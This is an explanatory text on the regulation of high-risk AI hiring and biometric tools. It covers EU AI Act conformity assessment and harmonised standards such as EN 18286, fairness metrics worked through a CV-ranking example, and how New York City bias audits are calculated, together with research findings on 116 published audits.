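To use the exemption for changes planned in advance, the provider of a system that keeps learning has to describe the changes in the technical documentation, explain how the system will continue to comply, and include test reports on the changes. It must also tell deployers about them. A statement that the model "will improve with use" would hardly be enough. A better plan would specify how often the provider will retrain the model, on what data, and what results would lead the provider to restore the previous version.

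An authority can, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life, allow a system onto its national market before the assessment is finished. The permission is temporary, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request permission during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

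### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime, and to check that the system still meets the requirements. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. If the provider has reason to think the system no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and tell the deployers concerned.

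Employers hold the most useful data about a ranking tool. The vendor may know every score its tool produced and still not know who got an interview, or whether the rejected applicants were mostly women. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so a careful vendor would use its contracts to require them to supply it.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Providers generally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

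Breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool is reportable. Such discrimination is much harder to notice than a lift accident, because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applicants by group. If neither the vendor nor the employer does this, the time limit for reporting it may never start.

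### A CV-ranking tool under internal control

Suppose the Toronto vendor from the earlier example is preparing to sell its CV-ranking tool in France. It trained the tool on Canadian CVs and past hiring decisions. In its risk assessment, the vendor identifies two main problems: the tool may have learned old preferences for men, and it may misread French qualifications. The vendor also foresees that some employers will use the tool for jobs it was not built for.

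The vendor obtains French data and decides, before testing, that women must reach the shortlist at a rate at least 90% of that for men. The first test gives 84%. The engineers find that the tool penalises career breaks, change the model and get 93%. They record both results, write instructions that name the jobs the tool is unsuitable for, and add a screen where recruiters can see the reasons for a score and overrule the score.

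A compliance team then goes through the steps of Annex VI. It finds that the developers never ran one of the robustness tests described in the documentation, and sends the tool back. Once they have run the test, a director signs the declaration. The vendor adds a digital CE mark to the login page, registers the tool and starts selling it. Under the plan in its documentation, the vendor will also retrain the model monthly and return to the previous model if the rate for women falls below 90% of the rate for men.

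This vendor behaved well, since it could have set the limit at 75% and passed on the first attempt. The Act requires thresholds to be "appropriate" but gives no number. With the lower limit, the vendor would still have had to take measures against unlawful discrimination, and an authority could later have disagreed that 75% was appropriate. The 84% figure stays in the vendor's documentation in the EU, whereas in New York City an employer would have had to publish the equivalent figure if that version had been in use at the time of the audit.

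### A face-matching system under Annex VII

A second company sells software that compares faces in recorded video with a database of known people. It makes one version for a private port operator, assuming data protection law allows the port to use it, and another for a police force. Both versions are remote biometric identification systems, and they need an outside assessment because no harmonised standards cover the system requirements yet.

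For the port version, the company chooses a notified body and makes its two applications. The notified body approves the quality management system but notices that the accuracy tests included few people over 60. It asks for more tests, considers the new ones inadequate and runs its own. Its tests show many false matches for older women, which it traces to gaps in the training data, and it refuses the certificate. The company retrains the model, applies again and receives a certificate for four years. When the company later wants to replace the matching algorithm, the notified body decides whether a supplement to the certificate is enough.

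The company cannot choose the assessor for the police version. Under Article 43, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems intended for law enforcement, immigration or asylum authorities. For police systems, that authority will be the data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. The company registers this version in a part of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and the entry leaves out the declaration and the instructions for use.

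The two versions also need extra safeguards while in use. Their logs must record when each search started and ended, which database the system searched, which images led to a match, and who verified the result. At the port, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

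### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union also reduced the paperwork for smaller providers without lowering the requirements for their AI systems. Small and medium-sized firms could already submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept, and slightly larger "small mid-caps" now can too. The original Act let only microenterprises meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. The amended Act extends this to all small and medium-sized firms that have no partner or linked companies.

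The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. This replaces its earlier duty to impose a compulsory template. Providers can adapt the plan to their own organisation, but authorities may find it harder to compare plans.

A system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on products with digital elements, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 which AI requirements can be limited for products covered by product-specific laws that already protect people at least as well.

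The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is now responsible for some outside assessments before sale. These cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, and the provider pays for them. These rules generally exclude AI in regulated products when it is built on the company's own model, so they will mainly affect biometric systems, such as an emotion recognition service from a large model developer.

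The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on the AI system itself and on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. Manufacturers will then use the machinery regulation's own assessment procedures. Until that regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

Aviation was already outside the AI Act's procedures. The amendments add a paragraph to each of seven articles of the aviation safety regulation, requiring the Commission to take the AI requirements "into account" when it makes detailed rules on AI safety components. This duty is weaker than the one for machinery, where the Commission must ensure a consistent level of protection by a fixed date. Aviation authorities keep their existing assessment procedures. The Commission has yet to write the detailed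 rules, which will determine how much of the AI Act applies to aircraft.

### Should providers assess their own systems?

The case against internal control is that the provider, which wants to sell the system, also chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, decides what risk is acceptable and declares that the system has passed. Firms in other industries also assess their own products, but a toy maker, for example, has to meet measurable limits. Requirements for "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk leave an AI provider under commercial pressure much more freedom. The people who bear the risk, such as job applicants, are usually not the provider's customers and have little influence over the provider.

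In the Act's preamble, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 125*, lawmakers accepted that complex high-risk systems call for outside assessment. But they limited it "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had gained their experience in product safety, where the risks are different. A certifier that has spent decades testing lifts may know little about discrimination in hiring. If every Annex III system needed a certificate, a few qualified assessors could face a long queue, which would delay careful vendors as well as careless ones.

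Cost is another reason. Notified bodies charge fees, and under Annex VII the provider must consult them about any change that could affect compliance. That would be a heavy burden for a small vendor that updates its software every week. A vendor might also put off useful corrections, such as fixing a minor bias, if they meant another review.

Liability gives no reason to prefer internal control to assessment by a notified body, because the provider signs the declaration under its "sole responsibility" in both cases. By drawing up the declaration, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance, and authorities can demand the evidence for years afterwards. The Act also provides for fines for giving them misleading information. These rules should deter outright lies, at least where firms expect an inspection, but they are less effective against a vendor that believes a weak test was good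 enough.

Outside assessment also has weaknesses. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. A notified body that depends on fees may not want a reputation for refusing certificates. Still, someone other than the provider examines the evidence, and the notified body must give reasons for its decision.

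The shortage of assessors is a good reason to delay outside assessment, but not to rule it out permanently. The rules for biometrics also weaken the case for internal control elsewhere. A biometric provider needs a notified body when there are no standards to follow, presumably because its own judgement is then less reliable. A hiring vendor still assesses itself when there are no standards, even though it has just as much freedom to set its own tests.

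The Commission can change this without a new law, because Article 43(6) lets it extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other Annex III uses. It could, for example, require a notified body to examine the documentation of hiring tools without also auditing each vendor's quality management. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will have little evidence of how well internal control has worked until well after December 2027, and much of that evidence will be in documents that only the providers have read.

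## Technical standards as the test of compliance in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". Before an assessor can check a test report against that requirement, someone has to decide what to measure, whose data to test on, and what result is good enough. The EU has given most of this work to private standards bodies.

### From a legal phrase to a test

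A standard for CV-ranking tools could require the provider to have several recruiters independently rate the same sample of applications, compare their ratings with the tool's scores, calculate a specified error measure, and repeat the test for each type of job. An assessor could check each step. The test would still need a pass mark, which the standard could either set or require the provider to set and explain.

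The European Commission described how such standards are made in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the drafts, and anyone can comment during a "public enquiry". The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and the request and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

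The presumption of conformity under Article 40 begins only when a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal of the European Union. An authority that disputes the compliance of a provider following that standard must then show why. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must justify it in full.

The Commission reviews standards using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. It should set requirements for the product, not for the firm's competence or resources, and it should avoid interpreting the law. This last criterion is hard to apply to a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy", because any figure a committee chose would be an interpretation of "appropriate".

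Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request, or deliver standards that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It can do so only if no listed standard covers the requirement and none is likely within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as listed standards, but departing from them is harder because the provider must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

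The standards bodies have missed their deadlines, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance would help a careful vendor choose its tests but would not give the vendor a presumption of conformity.

### One standard listed, the rest in draft

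In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliament, they missed that date. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. CEN and CENELEC probably could not have fixed these problems in the six months between that review and the August deadline.

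In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Drafts that are well received in the public enquiry can skip the usual final vote. The organisations aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

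So far one standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets out how a provider of AI systems should run the quality management that Article 17 requires. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard therefore gives a presumption of conformity, at least in the Commission's view.

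The Act is not entirely clear on whether the presumption of conformity under Article 40 extends to Article 17. In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the system itself. But the Commission still listed EN 18286, and a paragraph that the European Union added to Article 40 in July 2026 refers to a presumption for providers' obligations as well. A provider can therefore probably rely on the standard safely.

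EN 18286 changes only one part of the assessment for the vendor of a ranking tool, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything". The vendor now has an agreed way to show that its procedures for testing, documentation and design changes are adequate, but still has none for showing that the tool is accurate or treats women fairly.

The other standards were still in development in October 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority, lists the main drafts as of July. The trade union confederation ETUC, which takes part in JTC 21, reported in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) that the committee had finished the risk management draft in December and sent it to the Commission, and that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The German standards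 body DIN lists an English draft of the bias standard, dated November 2026, on its project page *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Listed on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft finished in December 2025, still in development |
| Quality of data sets | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
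| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Draft dated November 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

Accuracy has no row of its own. The only major European draft on the Luxembourg sheet with accuracy in its title covers computer vision, so it is of little use to a vendor of hiring tools. An international standard on measuring performance in classification and recommendation tasks would be more relevant, but it is also unfinished.

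A draft standard on bias dated November can hardly be finished by the end of the year, but the postponement of the high-risk rules allows more time. The Commission took about three months to list EN 18286 after its adoption, so a standard adopted by the summer of 2027 could be listed before the rules for hiring tools start to apply that December. Vendors would then have only a few months to redesign and retest their products.

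The July 2026 amendments also require the Commission to request standards that let a manufacturer show compliance with the AI Act and the relevant product law together.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Many vendors already advertise a certificate for a different standard, the international ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The certificate covers an organisation's AI management system, such as its policies, responsibilities and reviews.

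ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission considered it for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, finding that the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. Under the Act, a provider must manage risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could have an orderly system for protecting its own objectives and still neglect the applicants its tool rejects.

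A vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse many of its procedures for the European standard and concentrate on the differences. Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft European standard included notes for organisations already using ISO/IEC 42001 and an annex matching its structure to that of ISO/IEC 42001.

Even a perfect match with Article 17 would prove nothing about a particular system's accuracy, data or oversight. An employer shown the certificate in a sales pitch should also ask for the tool's declaration of conformity.

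### Fairness: what the law requires

Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that are likely to harm health and safety or damage fundamental rights, as well as those that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must take "appropriate" measures against these biases. The article emphasises feedback loops, in which a system's outputs become its later inputs, as when a ranking tool is retrained on the people it helped to hire.

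The Act does not name a fairness metric or set a threshold, and EU discrimination law does not set a numerical threshold either. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a "particular disadvantage" without an objective justification. Courts decide case by case how large the disadvantage has to be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a British length-of-service requirement for protection against unfair dismissal. The Court of Justice thought that this difference did not appear considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

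The strict conditions on using sensitive data apply to tests for bias by ethnicity, health or religion, but not to tests by sex or age. The July 2026 amendments moved those conditions from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and left them largely unchanged. They still include pseudonymisation, strict control over access, and a written explanation of why other data would not do. The amendments also extended the permission to use such data to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer can therefore check its own use of a ranking tool for ethnic bias, but Article 4a does not oblige it to.

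One of the conditions, that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data, makes testing awkward. An employer that relies on Article 4a to collect applicants' ethnicity apparently cannot pass the records to the vendor, even though only the vendor can change the model. The employer could still run the test and report the totals. It is less clear what happens when a notified body asks for the full access to a biometric provider's test data that Annex VII grants it.

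### Fairness: what a standard could settle

The draft bias standard, prEN 18283, is meant to supply the missing method. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias from data or from design choices such as the algorithm. The abstract includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the Act. That wording gives firms a large say in what counts as a problem, although the reference to the Act should stop a vendor from simply declaring a discriminatory outcome wanted.

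StandICT.eu's companion draft, *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, describes metrics for the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of data. An assessor could use them to check whether a ranking tool's French training data resembled French applicants, but representative data can still reflect decades of unfair hiring.

Choosing between measures of fairness is harder. CEN and CENELEC have adopted an international technical report on bias, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023). Its contents list includes equalised odds, equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality, and the same tool can pass on one of these measures and fail on another.

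Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones, whatever their sex, which makes 45 men and 31 women. The tool satisfies equalised odds, which compares the sexes separately among qualified and unqualified applicants. It does not satisfy demographic parity, which compares the shares of all men and all women shortlisted, because the women's rate is only 69% of the men's.

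Better engineering will not remove this conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified applicants shortlisted, and *f* the share of unqualified applicants shortlisted, then the group's overall rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same for men and women, their overall rates differ by

(*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*t* − *f*)

which here is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the two groups are equally qualified, or if *t* equals *f*, in which case the tool cannot tell good applicants from bad ones. To shortlist 45 women as well as 45 men, the vendor would have to let through at least 15 unqualified women. That is 21% of the unqualified women, against 10% of the unqualified men.

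Equalised odds also depends on who was labelled "qualified". If past recruiters who undervalued women assigned the label, the true number of qualified women may be closer to 50, and equalised odds would hide the recruiters' prejudice. Demographic parity doesn't depend on that label, but it treats any real difference in qualifications as bias.

In the earlier example, the Toronto vendor decided that women must reach the shortlist at 90% or more of the men's rate. That is a form of demographic parity with a threshold that the vendor invented. An assessor who opens its file has to decide:

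- whether demographic parity was the right measure for this tool, or whether the vendor should also have compared qualified applicants;
- whether 90% is strict enough, and why 85% would not have been;
- which groups the vendor should have tested, including combinations such as older women;
- whether the sample was large enough to distinguish a real gap from chance;
- whether a remaining gap has an objective justification.

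A standard could fairly easily settle the sample size and could require vendors to report several measures side by side. It is much less clear that a technical committee should choose the measure or the threshold. New York City made that choice in its own rules by prescribing a single ratio for every audit. In the EU, under internal control, the vendor answers these questions as its own assessor.

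### Should private bodies decide questions of rights?

Critics raised this problem while the AI Act was still a proposal. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standardisation. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt developed the criticism in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, later took a version of it to the Ombudsman. Put in steps, the argument is roughly this:

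1. Providers will nearly always follow the listed standards, so the standards determine in practice what the Act requires.
2. Some of the choices in those standards are about rights and values, not engineering.
3. The people who make these choices work in private organisations, largely behind closed doors, and industry is overrepresented among them.
4. Public institutions do too little to correct the result.
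5. Choices about fundamental rights need democratic and judicial control, so private standards bodies should not make them.

Harmonised standards are legally voluntary and the Act prevails over them, but few vendors will pay lawyers and engineers to design another way to comply when following the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The Court of Justice has also treated these standards as more than advice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) it held that they form part of EU law, and in a 2024 case brought by Public.Resource.Org it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

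JTC 21 could avoid writing value judgements into the standards by confining them to procedure. A draft on which the British standards body BSI has invited comments, apparently the one on risk management, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The committee thus avoids an ethical decision but leaves it to the firm that wants to sell the system. A critic who objects to a private committee choosing the level of risk should object at least as strongly to a single vendor choosing it. On bias, agreement may be impossible in any case. *Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, points out that the concept is highly contested even in technical fields, which makes consensus difficult.

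The evidence on who writes the standards is poor. Corporate Europe Observatory complains that a few large companies dominate. The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half in a survey of JTC 21's working groups, which was launched in March 2025. But the Commission admitted that it has no official statistics and that, on the committee's online platform, it can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, so Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients.

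Recognised organisations represent consumers, trade unions, small businesses and environmental groups in the standards process. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU contributes an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC, but this money has to cover their work on standards in every subject, not just AI. The environmental coalition appears to follow the AI work without taking much part.

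The Commission defends a strong role for industry by arguing that writing standards requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a good argument for having engineers write the test for sample size, but it doesn't explain why the companies being assessed should help decide how much inequality between applicants is tolerable.

It is easier to show that the standards process is secretive than that particular interests dominate it. CEN and CENELEC generally share their working documents only with the organisations that take part, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. The Commission argues that the Court's ruling on disclosure does not cover drafts, because they have no legal effect until they are listed. It also argues that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.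 The public can comment during the enquiry, but by then the experts have already decided which options to leave out. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Public authorities have more control over standards than critics sometimes suggest. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21 without a vote, and the Commission can refuse to list a standard. Parliament and the member states can object after a listing, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it. However, the Commission maintains that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows the correct procedure and fits the law. Since the law requires only "appropriate" measures against bias, a wide range of bias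 standards would fit.

The argument is therefore strongest for the few choices that the Act leaves open and engineering cannot settle, such as the fairness measure and the acceptable gap. It gives little reason to take logging formats away from JTC 21. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt favour standards that make providers disclose their ethical choices by default, so that others can judge them. For the ranking tool, that could mean publishing its results on several fairness measures and the reason for preferring one.

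The Commission could go further and choose a measure of bias for hiring tools in common specifications, which Article 41 expressly allows when standards do too little to protect fundamental rights. But it can do so only while no listed standard covers the requirement. If it lists a weak bias standard in 2027, it will have to withdraw the listing before it can write a better rule itself.

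## How a New York City bias audit is calculated, and what published audits show

Every bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144 must use the same measure of fairness, while the European standards bodies are still debating which measure to use. An auditor can calculate it on a spreadsheet from a list of applicants, their sex, their race or ethnicity, and the tool's results. It is harder to get data good enough to make the result meaningful.

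### The formulas

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) has one calculation for tools that select or classify applicants and another for tools that score them. For a tool that selects, the auditor starts with the selection rate of each group:

selection rate = applicants in the group who move forward ÷ all applicants in the group

If 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview after the employer uses the tool, their selection rate is 40%. For a tool that scores, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample, the score that divides it in half, and then calculates:

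scoring rate = applicants in the group who score above the median ÷ all applicants in the group

In both cases, the last step is to compare each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

If a tool selects 40% of Hispanic women, and white men have the highest selection rate, at 50%, the impact ratio for Hispanic women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.80. The group with the highest rate always has a ratio of 1. When a tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type.

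The auditor compares groups separately by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The groups come from the EEO-1, the federal form that companies with at least 100 employees have had to file since 1966 (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). With two sexes and seven categories of race or ethnicity, a full audit has 23 ratios. The federal vote in December to abolish the form created doubt, which DCWP could remove by copying the list of groups into its own rule.

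Comparing groups by sex and race together can show gaps that do not appear when each is considered separately. In the example audit in DCWP's rule, women have a ratio of 0.98 compared with men, and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.79.

### No pass mark, and the four-fifths rule

Neither the law nor the rule sets a minimum ratio. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action whatever an audit finds.

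Most people who read the audits therefore use the 0.8 threshold from the federal four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it was never the legal test for discrimination.

The four-fifths rule can miss large differences in rejection rates when a tool passes most people. If a tool passes 98% of men and 90% of women, the impact ratio is 0.92, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but women are five times as likely as men to be rejected.

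The EEOC voted in December to drop the rule. It said in its regulatory agenda, as reported by the National Law Review, that this would not change how other agencies interpret the guidelines. The federal government's personnel office had already removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. These changes do not affect what a New York City auditor has to calculate, because the city never adopted the 0.8 threshold.

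### Historical, pooled and test data

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on applicants or on employees up for promotion. The records can come from one employer or from several that use the same tool. DCWP does not require those employers to have hired for similar jobs, so a bank's audit could rely mostly on data about warehouse applicants at other firms. The auditor can limit the data to one region or period, but the published summary should explain why.

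Test data means any data other than historical data. An employer can rely on it only if there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant bias audit". DCWP has not defined that phrase and leaves the judgement to the auditor. It has also set no requirements for test data, so that good practice can develop. The summary must, however, explain why the auditor used test data and where it came from. Under the rule, an employer with three years of statistically significant records cannot use test data instead. An employment agency with only six months of records, too few to be significant, may use test data or join a pooled audit.

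Auditors may not guess applicants' sex or race from their names or use software to infer it. This avoids errors, but it means applicants who leave questions about sex or race blank do not count towards any ratio. The auditor only has to report how many there were.

An auditor may also omit the impact ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still report the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. A reader can work out the missing ratio from those figures.

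### What the employer must publish

The employer must publish a summary of its latest audit in the employment section of its website, or link to it there. According to DCWP, the summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also publish the date it started using the tool, and keep both the summary and that date online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

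The employer does not have to publish the full audit report or state which jobs the data covers, what score an applicant needs to get an interview, or how much of the data came from its own applicants. Without the last two facts, an applicant cannot tell whether a published ratio describes the employer they are applying to.

### How much difference missing applicants can make

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far a published ratio could move if the auditor knew every applicant's group. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, *s* of whom the tool selected, and there are *x* applicants of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two limits:

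*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

The selection rate is at its lower limit if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and at its upper limit if it selected them all. Dividing both limits by the highest known selection rate gives the limits for the impact ratio.

For example, the tool selects 250 of 500 applicants in group A, a rate of 0.50, and 126 of 300 in group B, a rate of 0.42. B's impact ratio is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84, just above four fifths. Another 100 applicants do not state their group. A's rate is 0.50 throughout the table.

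| The 100 unknown applicants | B's selection rate | B's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the city's audits | 126 ÷ 300 = 0.42 | 0.84 |
| All in B, none selected | 126 ÷ 400 = 0.315 | 0.63 |
| All in B, all selected | 226 ÷ 400 = 0.565 | 1.13 |
| 38 in B, none of them selected | 126 ÷ 338 = 0.373 | 0.75 |
| 38 in B, all of them selected | 164 ÷ 338 = 0.485 | 0.97 |

If all the unknown applicants belong to B, the ratio can lie anywhere from 0.63 to 1.13. At 1.13, B would be the most successful group, so under the city's definition its ratio would become 1 and A's would fall to 0.88. The last two rows make the milder assumption that the unknown applicants are divided between A and B in the same proportions as everyone else. The ratio could still be above or below 0.8.

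These limits are extreme, because a tool is unlikely to select all or none of 100 people. The employer normally knows how many of them the tool selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report this number. Even then, the range can remain wide. If the tool selected 45 of the 100, B's ratio could be as low as 0.66, if those 45 all belonged to A and the 55 rejected applicants all belonged to B, or as high as 1.10 in the opposite case. To narrow the range much further, the auditor would need some evidence of which group the unknown applicants belong to.

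### What researchers found in 116 audits

Gerchick and her five colleagues work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for civil rights, and at three universities. They looked for audits for about 18 months, starting when enforcement began in July 2023. Since they knew of no public register, they searched employers' careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, checked auditors' websites, compared lists with other researchers, and ran keyword searches. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the team saved permanent copies. They left out one report that disappeared before they could verify it.

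By early November 2024, a search had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. Thirty-one organisations, including several vendors, had posted the reports. All the audits were about hiring, or hiring and promotion together.

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% | Audits |
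| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% | Audits |
| Some applicants of unknown sex or race | 83% | Audits |
| Ratio could be below 0.8 if all unknown applicants belonged to the group | 70% | Impact ratios for which the limits could be worked out |
| The same, if unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones | 28% | The same ratios |
| No date of first use, although the law requires one | 86% | Audits |
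| Position not identifiable | 62% | Audits |
| Historical data | 75% | Reports |
| Test data | 16% | Reports |

An audit with 23 ratios counts toward the first figure if just one of them is low, so the figure does not mean that 53% of the tools discriminate. In an earlier search that Gerchick and colleagues describe, Lucas Wright and others found 13 reports containing 386 ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because, at about 30 ratios per report, 4% is roughly one low ratio per report.

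All of the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of comparisons separately and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of them. In 41% of those, a non-white group had a rate less than four fifths that of a white group, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios probably reflect real disadvantage for non-white applicants, but chance also produces low ratios, especially in small groups.

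A ratio above 1 should be impossible, because the city's formula divides by the highest rate. Most of the audits with such ratios came from one auditor, DCI Consulting Group, which assessed HireVue tools used by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Because of how DCI combined data, the comparison group sometimes did not have the highest rate. Another audit excluded groups that made up less than 2% of the sample when choosing the comparison group, but still published their ratios.

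The choice of comparison group can decide whether a ratio looks acceptable. Suppose the earlier example also had a very small group C with a selection rate of 0.60. Group B's ratio would be 0.84 when compared with A but only 0.70 when compared with C. Auditors have a sensible statistical reason not to judge everyone against a handful of people, but two auditors who choose differently will publish different results for the same tool.

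For test data, at least one auditor invented applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores do not depend on race or sex, so the ratios will be near 1, apart from chance, even if the real tool is badly biased. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such audits provide no evidence about how the tool treats applicants, but the rule allowed them because it set no requirements for test data.

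Gerchick and colleagues also noticed identical results in reports posted by different employers, which they call "silent duplicates". The reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to draw partly on the same analyses. All the duplicates appeared in DCI audits, and all but one of the reports concerned HireVue tools. This does not show misconduct, since the law lets employers share an audit, but several reassuring reports may repeat the same evidence. The 116 audits are therefore not all independent, and the percentages in the table give more weight to tools with many reports.

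The researchers found a 2024 successor for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, so applicants may have learned nothing about the past year from those yearly audits.

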